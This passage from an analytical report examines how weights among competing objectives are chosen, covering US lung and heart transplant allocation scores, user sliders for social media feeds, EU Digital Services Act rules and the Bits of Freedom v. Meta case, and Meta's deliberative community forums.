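| 2 : 1 | 15% | 236 | 24.07% | 288 |
| 2 : 1 | 20% | 247 | 23.86% | 245 |

Valapour and colleagues compared six weightings, with ten runs each, using patients on the list in 2018 and 2019. They found 36% to 47% fewer waiting-list deaths than under the old rules. Such a large improvement under every option made it easy to agree on a change, but choosing among the six was harder. At a 1:1 ratio, raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% shortened the median trip by 70 miles and added 9 deaths. Raising it again to 20% saved only 47 more miles and added 11 more deaths. The number of added deaths per mile saved therefore rose from 0.13 to 0.23, although differences this small may partly be chance.

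The committee chose the first of the six options, with a 1:1 ratio and 10% for efficiency. All three 2:1 options beat it on both waiting-list deaths and distance, so it is not on the Pareto front for those two measures alone. It is on the front when deaths after transplant are also counted, because it has the lowest rate of the six.

Miller and Alcorn report that the chosen weights gave the best modeled survival across the periods before and after transplant combined. The published totals do not obviously support this. The 2:1 option with the same efficiency weight had 29 fewer waiting-list deaths and a death rate after transplant that was 0.27 percentage points higher. It would take about 10,700 transplants for that higher rate to offset the 29 fewer deaths. *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score on Lung Transplant Waitlist* counts just 6,398 in adults over the 31 months to September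 2024. The committee's combined measure may have counted survival differently. The committee also had other reasons to choose equal weights: survey respondents favored them, and the score covers five years rather than two.

For other attributes, the committee looked for the point where more weight stopped helping. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied machine learning to the simulation data to test more weightings. Transplant rates for children varied widely when childhood had a weight below 10%, and hardly improved above 20%. A weight over 10% on blood type risked leaving patients with types A and AB worse off than those with O and B. Findings like these let a committee avoid some hard moral choices, because it doesn't have to decide whether children deserve more weight once extra weight no longer gets them more lungs.

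### Which options to show

Someone also has to decide which points on a front a committee will see. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) compares three ways of choosing a short list. Uniformity picks options that are as different from each other as possible. Coverage makes sure that every omitted option is close to one on the list. Directed coverage, which the paper proposes, counts only the ways in which an omitted option is better than the listed one, since nobody loses anything where the listed option is better.

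The lung simulations show how much the method can matter. On waiting-list deaths and distance alone, four of the six options are on the front. If each measure runs from 0 for the worst of the four to 1 for the best, and the list has room for two, the three methods choose as follows:

| Method | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | 2 : 1, efficiency 10% | 1 : 1, efficiency 20% |
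| Coverage | 2 : 1, efficiency 15% | 1 : 1, efficiency 20% |
| Directed coverage | 2 : 1, efficiency 15% | 2 : 1, efficiency 20% |

Uniformity selects the two extreme options. Directed coverage leaves out the 1:1 option, which has 33 more deaths than the 2:1 option with the same efficiency weight and saves only nine miles. A committee shown the first list would probably have a different discussion from one shown the third.

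Boehmer and Wittmann treat the objectives as voters and the options as candidates, and test the methods against principles like those for elections. Under uniformity and coverage, improving an option can remove it from the list. This never happens under directed coverage, but that method can leave out an unusual option that ordinary coverage would keep. Finding the best list under uniformity or coverage is easy with two objectives, but Boehmer and Wittmann prove that it is NP-hard with three, so no known method is fast in every case.

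People affected by a decision can also help determine which options exist. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, did this for the energy supply of a German university campus. They interviewed eleven stakeholders about their objectives, used the answers to steer a computer model toward 691 different energy plans, and then ranked the plans by the stakeholders' preferences. This order lets people check their weights against specific plans. Someone may find the plan that their weights rank first unacceptable, perhaps because a weighted sum lets a large gain on one objective offset a terrible result on another. The lung survey came before the simulations, so its respondents could not check their answers this way.

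### Public comment and the first corrections

They could still object to the proposal itself during public comment in August and September 2021. Most comments on the main weights were favorable. Some people argued that survival after transplant should count for less than urgency because doctors can't predict it as well. The formula by Milli, Pierson and Garg supports this argument because it gives noisier predictions smaller weights. The committee kept the weights equal on the ethical ground that an organ should do as much good as possible. The proposal went to the board in December 2021, and the score took effect in March 2023.

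Within months, the transplant rate for patients with type O blood fell. These patients can receive lungs only from type O donors, about half the total, while everyone else can also receive type O lungs. The old rules had protected them by putting patients with the donor's exact blood type first, and the new score dropped that priority. The committee had relied on simulations to set the weight for blood type at 5%, but Neeraj Sinha, a commenter on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* who works at one of the network's member institutions, writes that the simulations had underestimated the effect on type O patients. In September 2023 OPTN corrected the score by changing how many points each blood type received.

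The score does not always determine who gets the lungs. Procurement organizations sometimes skip down the list to place an organ before it deteriorates, and in 2024 they did so for about 15% of lungs. HRSA found that the practice had grown since the new score began. One possible reason is that the score spreads the top candidates over more hospitals. According to OPTN's minutes of November 17, 2025, a committee member calculated that working through the first 20 patients could take at least 11 hours, because hospitals get an initial hour to answer and then half an hour per patient.

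At the same meeting, a member said the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. A government representative replied that the improvements could not be credited to the score alone. That is fair, but the skipping cannot be blamed on the score alone either. Members pointed out that compliance had recently improved without any change to the score.

### An emergency change of weights

In the fall of 2025, the committee wanted to help type O patients more. OPTN's minutes of October 14 describe simulations in which giving blood type more weight left total waiting-list deaths and median travel distance stable. The board told the committee to first address skipped patients by considering changes that would make lungs easier to place.

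With about a month to work, the committee looked at three new distance curves, each with its own efficiency weight. With its preferred curve and a weight of 15%, the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14, and lungs traveled about 100 nautical miles less. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error. A registry representative warned that short patients, who already wait longer and are more often women, could be disadvantaged. According to OPTN's minutes of November 13, a member also worried about patients who were close to needing hospital care and likely to get worse.

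On November 17, twelve members voted to change nothing while they watched the trend. Asked which option they would pick if the board insisted on a change, nine chose the 15% weight and three abstained. Three days later, the board adopted that weight as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN's summary of the board meeting. The change expires twelve months after taking effect unless the board adopts or replaces it after public comment (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, 2025).

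The board took the five points from every other attribute in proportion. This seemingly neutral method was also a choice, and it cut type O patients from 5 points to 4.72, two years after OPTN had corrected the score in their favor. Sinha opposed the change, but argued that if it stayed, all five points should come from the points given for being a child, because a child with 15 points would still outrank any adult. That claim is too strong, because an adult with five days to live gets more than 22 points for urgency alone and could still rank above a child who can wait most of a year.

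Much of the criticism was about the process. A patient group called the Lung Transplant Foundation and an international society of heart and lung specialists objected that the board had overruled its experts and skipped the usual comment period. LifeLink of Florida, a procurement organization that might have been expected to welcome an easier list, also questioned in a comment to OPTN the difference between the committee's advice and the board's decision. The board had a reason to act, since carefully chosen weights achieve little if people don't follow the list. But the change took effect six months after the vote, which makes it harder to see why the board could not have taken comments first.

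### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

OPTN had planned similar scores for other organs, but that work was on hold in November 2025, when board members discussed restarting it. Kidneys and hearts therefore still have no composite score in use. The heart score was still under consideration in October 2026, according to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026).

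Their paper takes up a second objection to the lung survey, that it asked people how important an attribute was without telling them what a weight on it would do. They argue that such surveys confuse means with ends. Somebody who wants fewer deaths on the waiting list may answer that urgency is very important, but cannot know how many deaths a weight of 25 would prevent or what else it would change. The lung committee did look at consequences before settling the weights, and OPTN published an online tool that shows how different weights reorder sample patients. But this left the judgment about consequences mostly to the committee.

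Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to choose between two sets of results for the whole country. In one example, the second option would give 0.7 more years of life per donated heart and prevent 692 waiting-list deaths a year, but 55 fewer people from poor communities would get a transplant. Participants could also answer that the choice was too close to call.

Each answer rules out some weights. Suppose there are only two objectives, with weights w and 1 − w. Someone who prefers results of (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8) must have a w above 0.5. If they also prefer (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), then 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w) is greater than w, so w must be between 0.5 and 0.67.

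The algorithm does this with six objectives. It asks up to 30 questions about pairs chosen to cut through the middle of the range of weights still possible. If the remaining range is too wide, it switches to a second method, which takes a large set of candidate answers, has the person rank a random sample, and discards every candidate the ranking rules out as the best. This method is slower than the first, which can stall, but it is certain to finish if the person's answers are consistent. In tests with simulated users who made mistakes, the combination had 30% less error than the most efficient earlier algorithm.

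Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the study, answering 40 questions on average. Their average weights were as follows, with the standard deviation measuring how much the weights varied between participants.

| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant | 0.12 | 0.09 |
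| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from poor communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance traveled | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The researchers then asked each person ten more questions to test the weights, which predicted 76% of the answers. Language models that also read people's written explanations did no better. This supports using a weighted sum, but it leaves about a quarter of the answers unexplained. Some of those may be mistakes, and others may come from people who wanted something like a floor, which a weighted sum cannot express.

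Finally, the researchers trained a program to allocate hearts using the average weights and tested it on records from April to December 2019. The table compares it with the current US rules and a rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years.

| | Current rules | Most years gained | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
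| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| The same, poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| The same, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best possible total | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The program came close to the best possible total, which assumes perfect knowledge of the future, and beat the current rules on everything except distance. Most of the improvement does not depend on the survey, because the simple rule reaches 92% without it. Compared with the simple rule, the elicited weights mainly improve fairness, raising transplant rates by 5.4 points for patients from poor communities and 3.3 points for the biologically disadvantaged. All these figures rely on a simulator, which can miss an important effect, as the trouble with type O blood shows.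 Such an error would not invalidate the weights, since people gave them for results in general and not for one particular forecast.

Asking about outcomes does not broaden the group of people who answer. The 26 participants were fewer and probably less varied than the 196 in the lung survey, and the results exclude those who gave up partway, after eight questions on average. The participants also disagreed a good deal. On transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so a few people must have cared about this far more than the rest. Averaging is only one way to combine their views, and with so few participants, another 26 people could have produced noticeably different weights.

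## Sliders that let users set the weights

A feed is ranked separately for each user, so two people who disagree about how much tradition or novelty should count can each have the weights they want. Patients waiting for a donated heart must share one set of weights, because each heart can go to only one of them. The usual tool for letting users set their own weights is a slider. Researchers based mainly at Stanford University, including some who audited the values in X's feed, have built and tested a set of sliders for X.

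### How the program re-ranks a feed

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, use the same 19 basic values as that audit. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who devised the list, arranges them in a circle. Neighbors such as caring and equality tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. The system works in four steps:

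1. A browser extension collects a pool of posts, up to about 270 in the experiments, from the user's For You feed.
2. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads each post's text, images and links, together with definitions of the values and two examples that the researchers scored by hand. It gives the post a score from 0 to 6 on every value.
3. The user sets a slider for each value between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more), in steps of 0.25. A slider left at 0 has no effect.
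4. A program sorts the posts by the weighted sum of their scores, with the slider settings as the weights. Tied posts stay in X's order.

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5 and wealth to −0.5, and leaves the other sliders alone. Four invented posts would score as follows.

| Post | Caring | Tradition | Wealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors cook a holiday meal for a sick friend | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
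| Photos of a village festival | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A man thanks his mother and shows off his new sports car | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A joke about a cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the relative sizes of the settings matter, so halving all three would leave the order unchanged. If the user moves just one slider, a setting of 0.25 produces the same feed as a setting of 1, so the slider can only raise, lower or ignore that value. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a similar extension for X that has a larger library of values and offers only those three options.

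Posts that contradict a value score 0, the same as posts unrelated to it. A user who raises the weight on tradition therefore cannot push posts that mock it below posts about the weather. Users also can't use the sliders to set conditions, such as counting caring only in political posts.

The model's labels are about as good as a person's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while one person's scores differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. People evidently disagree by about a point on what a post expresses, so some users will find a slider labeled "respect" does not match what they mean by respect.

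### Whether people could recognize and steer the result

In the first experiment, in March 2025, 141 American users of X completed a 57-question survey of their values. The researchers then showed each person two lists of twenty posts for each of their four most important values that also appeared in the feed. One list had the posts that scored highest on that value, and the other had the posts X ranked highest from the same pool. Participants had to say which list contained more of the value. They were right 76.1% of the time, and 52 of them got all four answers right, about six times as many as guessing would produce.

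In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the sliders themselves while watching the feed change. Some could move only one slider, others up to two, three, four or five, and a final group all 19. They then saw new posts in two unlabeled lists and had to pick the list that followed their settings.

Someone who can't tell the lists apart will still be right half the time. The last column of the table corrects for this by assuming that people either recognized the list or guessed.

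| How the feed was ranked | Correct answers | Recognized, if the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|
| By one important value from the survey | 76.1% | 52% |
| By one slider | 72.6% | 45% |
| By two or more sliders | 61.5% | 23% |

With several sliders, people could apparently recognize their own settings in fewer than one trial in four. The drop from one slider to several was statistically significant, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and they found no clear further decline as people moved more sliders. Results also varied by value. In the first experiment, participants picked the right list about 90% of the time for caring but 47% of the time for avoiding upsetting others, which is no better than chance.

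Part of the difficulty may come from the arithmetic. If a user only lowers one value, every post without that value scores 0, and those posts stay at the top in X's order. When the value is rare, the resulting feed is so close to X's that nobody could tell them apart.

Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings correlated moderately with their survey answers (0.39 on average). Their new feeds gained much more content about the welfare of others than about personal success. The new order of posts barely correlated with X's (0.06), which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take as a sign that current rankers do not reflect the values users want. That inference is weak, because sorting posts by length would probably also give a correlation near zero. The blind comparisons are better evidence that the sliders change feeds in ways people can see.

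Neither experiment shows that people would choose to keep the new feed, since each lasted a single session. The program also reorders only posts that X has already picked using its own weights, so engagement still determines which posts are available, even though it has no slider.

### What live platforms let users change

The large platforms have added many controls since 2025, but most of them concern subject matter.

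| Control | What the user changes | Does it change a weight between objectives? |
|---|---|---|
| Research sliders for X | How much each of 19 values counts | Yes, among posts X has already picked |
| Instagram's "Your Algorithm" | Topics to see more or less of | No |
| TikTok's "Manage Topics" | How often certain topics appear | No |
| TikTok's slider for AI-generated content | How much AI-made content appears | No, only how much of one kind of content appears |
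| Bluesky's custom feeds | Which ranker orders the posts | Sometimes, by switching to a feed with other aims |

Instagram introduced its control for short videos in December 2025 and had extended it to the whole app by June 2026, according to its *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Users see an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations, and can remove topics or type in new ones. A person who adds running will see more running videos, but Instagram still decides whether to favor the ones people watch longest or the ones they are gladdest to have seen. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that the system responded quickly to a request for snowboarding, but mislabeled a skiing clip as snowboarding. Users can't ask for fewer ads. Platforms insert ads after the ranking is done, when they assemble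 the feed, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's comparison of feed algorithms.

TikTok's topic sliders cover just over ten topics, such as travel, nature and sports. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) notes that the settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely." In November 2025 the company added a slider for AI-generated videos, which eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* (2025) describes as working like the topic sliders. The AI slider comes closer to letting users weight a value, since many people who turn it down presumably care about authenticity, but it doesn't change how TikTok weighs watch time against anything else.

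Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, goes furthest. Anyone can write a ranker, called a custom feed, and anyone else can use it. Researchers call such a service middleware, because it stands between the platform and its users. Some custom feeds have different objectives. One promotes artists with few followers, and another, which *Paper Skygest* (2026) mentions, favors people who rarely post. But nearly all the creators interviewed for *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) rely on matching keywords, so their feeds mostly select topics as well. Creators also lack much of the data on user behavior that Bluesky has, and they work unpaid. The creator of a custom feed chooses its weights, if it has any, but subscribers can easily switch to another feed.

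Real sliders for objectives are rare outside research, although Tournesol, a nonprofit video recommender, lets users adjust how much its criteria count.

### How many people use controls, and which kind

Stray and colleagues reported that controls get little use, and the same appears to be true on Bluesky. In January 2026, Zhou, Wang and Zhang found 88,302 custom feeds, of which 44% had no likes. Among the rest, the median feed had three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The total was 1.32 million likes across about 33 million accounts, so at most 4% of accounts had liked a feed. The true share is probably lower, because some people like several feeds. In an earlier count, *Bluesky* (2024) found 139,033 users who had liked feeds 295,902 times, an average of about two likes each.

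Likes are an imperfect measure of use because people can add a feed to their home screen without liking it, and Bluesky keeps that private. Many accounts are also dormant. Only about a million people used Bluesky daily in October 2025, so the share among active users must be higher. Even so, a network that advertises "algorithmic choice" probably attracts people who want it, which makes the low numbers stronger evidence of weak demand.

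Companies can predict that few people will use a control, and may have reasons to prefer that. According to KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a Georgetown University study of court documents, Meta correctly forecast that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. TikTok's leadership at first required that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%. This limited how well a user control could work, and it was a floor on engagement like the one Zuckerberg set for Facebook's ranking.

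Would a better interface help? Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, asked 121 people to adjust film recommendations for relevance, novelty and diversity. Each person used one of four designs:

- Three linked sliders, where raising one lowers the others.
- The same sliders, except that the program quietly gave relevance more weight than the user had asked for.
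- Buttons to ask for less or more of a quality than last time, where "more" doubled its weight and "less" halved it.
- Plus and minus buttons for distributing a limited supply of virtual coins.

People were about equally effective with three of the designs, and none was clearly the best. The researchers included the secretly adjusted sliders because people in an earlier study had asked for much more novelty and diversity than they later accepted. The new data are consistent with this. People picked films that were, on average, more relevant and less novel than those they were offered, even when the lists followed their own settings.

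When a system asks users for their preferences seems to matter more than how the control is designed. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an extension for YouTube's short videos that asks for preferences while people watch. If someone sees several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest avoiding video games. The extension then imitates viewing behavior to steer YouTube's recommendations, and also inserts or removes videos itself. In a ten-day trial, eight people used this version and seven used one that left it to them to bring up their preferences.

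| | Prompted while watching | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching what the user wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

Participants rated both versions as easy to use. The trial was small, and the gap might have narrowed with time because the feeds in the right-hand column were improving by about six percentage points per session. Most changes were very simple. People mainly marked a video as a good or bad example of what they wanted, and seldom edited the description of a preference.

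*PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) compared three sets of controls on Bluesky with ten participants. More controls did not necessarily feel like more work. Being able to check and correct the result mattered more, and this is difficult on a platform that hides how a setting affects the order.

### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms. They must identify the most significant criteria, give the reasons for the parameters' relative importance, and list any options users have to change them. If a platform offers several ways to order posts, it must let users select one and switch at any time, through a control that is directly and easily accessible where the ranking appears.

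Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like a person's interests or behavior. The European Commission describes this as an option to turn off personalized content.

Neither article requires platforms to let users choose the weights. Article 27 covers whatever options a platform decides to offer, and a platform can give reasons for a parameter's importance without disclosing its numerical weight. The feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological or the default. It could show everyone in a country the same popular posts, ranked by weights the company chose.

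*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) points out that Recital 70, in the law's preamble, refers to letting users "influence how information is presented to them." The law's articles guarantee much less, roughly a switch between the company's personalized ranking and one alternative.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Even a switch to a chronological feed has led to a court case. Facebook and Instagram had the option, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned to the personalized feed when users closed them. In April 2025, Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, joined other organizations in a complaint to the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta. Talks with the company failed, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and the group asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order before the Dutch election of October 29.

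On October 2 the court ruled that Meta was violating Articles 27(3) and 38. The judges reasoned that a user who turns off profiling has made an active choice, and that moving to another part of the app is not a deliberate decision to reverse it. They said that making people choose again each time causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to reach and to keep users' choices when they moved around or reopened the apps. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

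Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri observes that if both arguments had been accepted, Meta would never have had to comply. On October 28, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta made the changes for most users on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling, but roughly 4% had to wait until mid-March.

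In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on March 10 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The court rejected the group's complaint that a small downward arrow on Instagram was too obscure a sign for a menu. It did not consider whether the chronological feed unlawfully lacked useful functions, because the group had not attached a claim to that point.

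The result is still provisional. Meta stopped contesting the finding of a violation for this appeal, but said it would dispute it in full proceedings. In May it took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri warns that a win for Meta could return Dutch users to the version used in the rest of the EU. The Commission has not issued detailed guidance on Article 27(3), and in August 2025 it was still seeking outside experts to find out, among other things, how often people use such options.

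### The argument from self-rule

The Dutch judges relied on an idea that also underlies the case for sliders, which is that people should govern their own lives. As an argument about weights, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The order of a feed affects what a person reads, how they spend their time and, to some extent, what they think.
2. People have a right to decide matters that mainly concern themselves.
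3. How much each value counts in a person's feed mainly concerns that person.
4. People can judge which tradeoff suits them, and can express it through the controls.
5. So each person should set the weights for their own feed.

The audits of X support the first premise, and few people would reject the second as a general rule. The conclusion also gets some support from the fact that users want different things. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that some people want no misinformation in their feeds, while others want to see what their relatives are reading so they can discuss it with them. No single weight on accuracy would suit both groups.

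**Low use.** Fabbri asks whether people will use more control if they get it, and the evidence so far suggests that most won't. This does not refute the argument for giving them control, since a right can be worth having even if few people exercise it. Few patients ask for their medical records, for example, but they should still be able to get them. The trial of prompts during viewing also indicates that low use is partly due to design. But low use does undermine a company's claim that sliders make its ranking the users' own choice, because people who never touch a control may be satisfied or may not know it exists. The Dutch court refused to treat ordinary navigation as consent to profiling, and treating inaction as consent to a set of weights seems no better.

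Self-rule is a reason to let users set their own weights, but it doesn't settle what to show the large majority who never do. No default is neutral. A chronological feed favors accounts that post often, and the effect of equal weights depends on the units used to measure each value.

A platform could make everyone set the sliders when they join. That would give more people a say, but newcomers don't yet know what the sliders do. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) makes the related point that controls are useless to people who sense something is wrong but don't know which control to change. A platform could also take the average settings of people who use the sliders and apply them to everyone else, but the two groups may differ.

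People can have views about a default even if they would never change a setting. People v. Big Tech (2024), a campaign network, commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland. In the poll, 61% were in favor of platforms ending profiling by default and relying on what users decide they want to see, and 9% were opposed. The question was worded attractively and mentioned no drawbacks, so the size of the majority means little. But a default applies to everyone who does not choose, so setting it is a collective decision even if each user can adjust their own sliders.

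**Momentary and considered preferences.** The fourth premise is that people have a settled view of the tradeoff. In the film study, people asked for novelty and then chose more familiar films. Choosing a familiar film one night doesn't prove that the wish for variety was insincere, though the slider settings may reflect what people like to think they want rather than what they really want. Barua and colleagues try to serve the preferences people would have after reflection, rather than the ones their clicks show, because users may regret what they watched on impulse.

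Self-rule usually means following a user's considered preferences, but a slider set eight months ago is not necessarily more considered than this morning's clicks. Prompts can keep the settings current, though the designer then decides when to ask and what to suggest. Correcting users' weights without telling them, as one version of the film sliders did, might produce lists they like better, but it overrides their choices while appearing to respect them. Users could also decide how much their own impulses should count. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention that predicted engagement could become another term in their sum, with its own weight. A user could then lower that weight for news and raise it for a dull train ride.

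Controls may also do nothing. Stray and colleagues distinguish having control from feeling in control, so satisfaction with a slider is poor evidence that it works. This makes the blind tests on X valuable, even though people did badly with several sliders. If users can't recognize the effect of their settings, they can't correct a mistake, and the fourth premise fails for them in practice.

**Effects on other people.** The third premise is the hardest to defend. Someone who sets equality and tolerance to −1 still votes, and other people live with the result. If many users make the same choice, people who write about those subjects lose their audience, and others may change what they post, as the Polish party did on Facebook. Stray and colleagues warn more generally that society may suffer if recommenders serve only individual well-being.

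A defender of sliders can reply that a company's weights also affect other people, on a far larger scale, so the objection is not a reason to leave the choice to the company. We also let people choose their own newspapers, despite the effects on elections. And the settings people chose in the second experiment mostly moved feeds toward concern for others. This result is only mildly reassuring, because people may choose more admirable values in a study than at home, and an average can hide a minority who want the opposite.

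Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can adjust the weights. For example, a platform could let people reduce posts about equality to the level that the lowest tenth of users see, but no further. This would preserve most of a user's freedom while preventing anyone from muting a value completely. But this floor exists partly for the sake of other people, so the argument from self-rule can't justify letting each user set it.

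## Meta's deliberative forums

When a platform limits how far users can move a slider, or picks a default for people who never touch one, it decides for everybody. One way to involve users is to bring together a sample of them, give them time to study the question and ask for their judgment. Meta has done this six times since 2022, in what it calls Community Forums. Meta gives these figures:

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
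|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (pilot) | Misleading climate posts on Facebook | 5 | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying in virtual reality | 32 | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | Principles for AI chatbots | 4 | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | AI agents | 5 | 887 |
| November 2025 | AI agents, with five other companies | 2 | 503 |
| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | 2 | 550 |

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy, ran the pilot with Meta. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has worked on all the later forums.

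### How a deliberative poll works

The Stanford forums use a method called Deliberative Polling, which has four steps:

1. Survey firms question a sample of people and invite some of them to take part.
2. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An outside advisory committee checks these for balance.
3. Over a weekend, participants alternate between video discussions in groups of eight to ten and sessions in which competing experts answer the groups' questions. Software manages the speaking queue, nudges quiet members to talk and intervenes if someone is uncivil.
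4. Participants answer the original questions again. A control group answers both times without joining the discussions.

The control group shows how much opinion would have changed anyway:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

If support for a proposal rises by 12 points among participants and by 3 points in the control group, the estimated effect of deliberation is 9 points. The shifts below are participants' raw changes, without the control group's change subtracted.

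### Bullying in virtual reality, 2022

The December 2022 forum was mainly about "members-only" spaces in virtual reality, where people may expect privacy but can also harass each other. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll*, 14 survey firms recruited social media users, who deliberated in 23 languages and rated 56 proposals from 0 to 10. The table shows support for some of the proposals on members-only spaces.

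| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video recordings | 59% | 71% |
| Where bullying is repeated, make the creator take a course on moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Make such spaces less visible to users | 53% | 63% |
| Warn users who enter them | 76% | 85% |
| Ban their creators from making more members-only spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove such spaces | 39% | 43% |

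The 12-point rise for video access is the largest in Stanford's summary. Participants wanted platforms to intervene more, but most still rejected the harshest penalties. Making a space less visible comes closest to a ranking decision, but the question did not specify how much less visible, or what the platform should give up to achieve that.

### Principles for chatbots, 2023

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe recruitment for the next forum in more detail. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Of the 5,476 who were interested, the organizers invited 3,974 and assigned the other 1,502 to the control group. The forum had 1,545 participants, 39% of those invited and about 9% of those interviewed.

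YouGov weighted the answers to match each country's population on traits such as age, gender and education. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results generalize to the four populations. That seems too confident, because people join YouGov's panels by choice, and weighting by age cannot correct for an unusual interest in technology. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after its release. The control group came from the same pool of interested people, which makes the comparison fairer. But 74% of its members finished, so the people who gave up a weekend may still have differed from the control group.

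The largest shifts among the 38 proposals were about 16 points. In the United States, opposition to chatbots using past conversations without telling the user rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. Support fell 9.7 points and "don't know" answers fell 6.5, so some people probably formed an opinion rather than changed one. In Spain, support for humanlike chatbots rose from 37.7% to 53.7%.

The answers also show that a poll like this cannot supply weights, because people who rate proposals one at a time can approve of conflicting aims, while a ranker has to trade one against the other. After deliberating, 65% of Brazilian participants agreed that chatbots should use data such as people's online activity to personalize their responses, but 61% agreed that chatbots should prioritize standardized responses that don't rely on such data. At least 26% must have supported both. The heart transplant study avoided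 this problem by making people choose between complete sets of results.

### What Meta chose and what it changed

Meta decided what the forums would discuss. In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*, Harris (2022) wrote as Meta's vice president of governance that the company had chosen to focus on closed virtual spaces. He called the recommendations "non-binding" and promised that Meta would publish the results and explain any action it took. Meta also chose the four countries for the 2023 forum.

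Meta says the forum on bullying directly influenced its decision to offer "mute assist," an automatic speech-detection tool, to creators in Horizon, its virtual world. The tool is for public worlds, which the questionnaire covered, but the forum's main subject was members-only spaces. Meta does not say whether it made spaces with repeated bullying less visible.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that the forum's results guided notifications about chatbots' activities, the company's policy on what chatbots remember, and a more neutral default style for AI agents. It cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations if users know about it. In each country, between 74% and 84% of participants agreed. Support was higher, at 78% to 88%, if users could also see and delete their history, a condition Meta doesn't mention.

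Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists findings but no change to a product. It may be too early for one, since Meta says its forums often deal with long-term questions. Even where Meta names a change, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have decided differently without the forum.

### The closest a panel has come to a feed

None of the forums has set a weight in a working feed, according to the accounts published by Meta, Stanford and BIT. The 2022 pilot came closest. Meta wanted to know what to do about climate posts that might mislead people but contained no claim that fact-checkers could prove false. Three online assemblies voted on four options: inform users, reduce the posts' spread (for example by ranking them lower), prohibit them, or do nothing.

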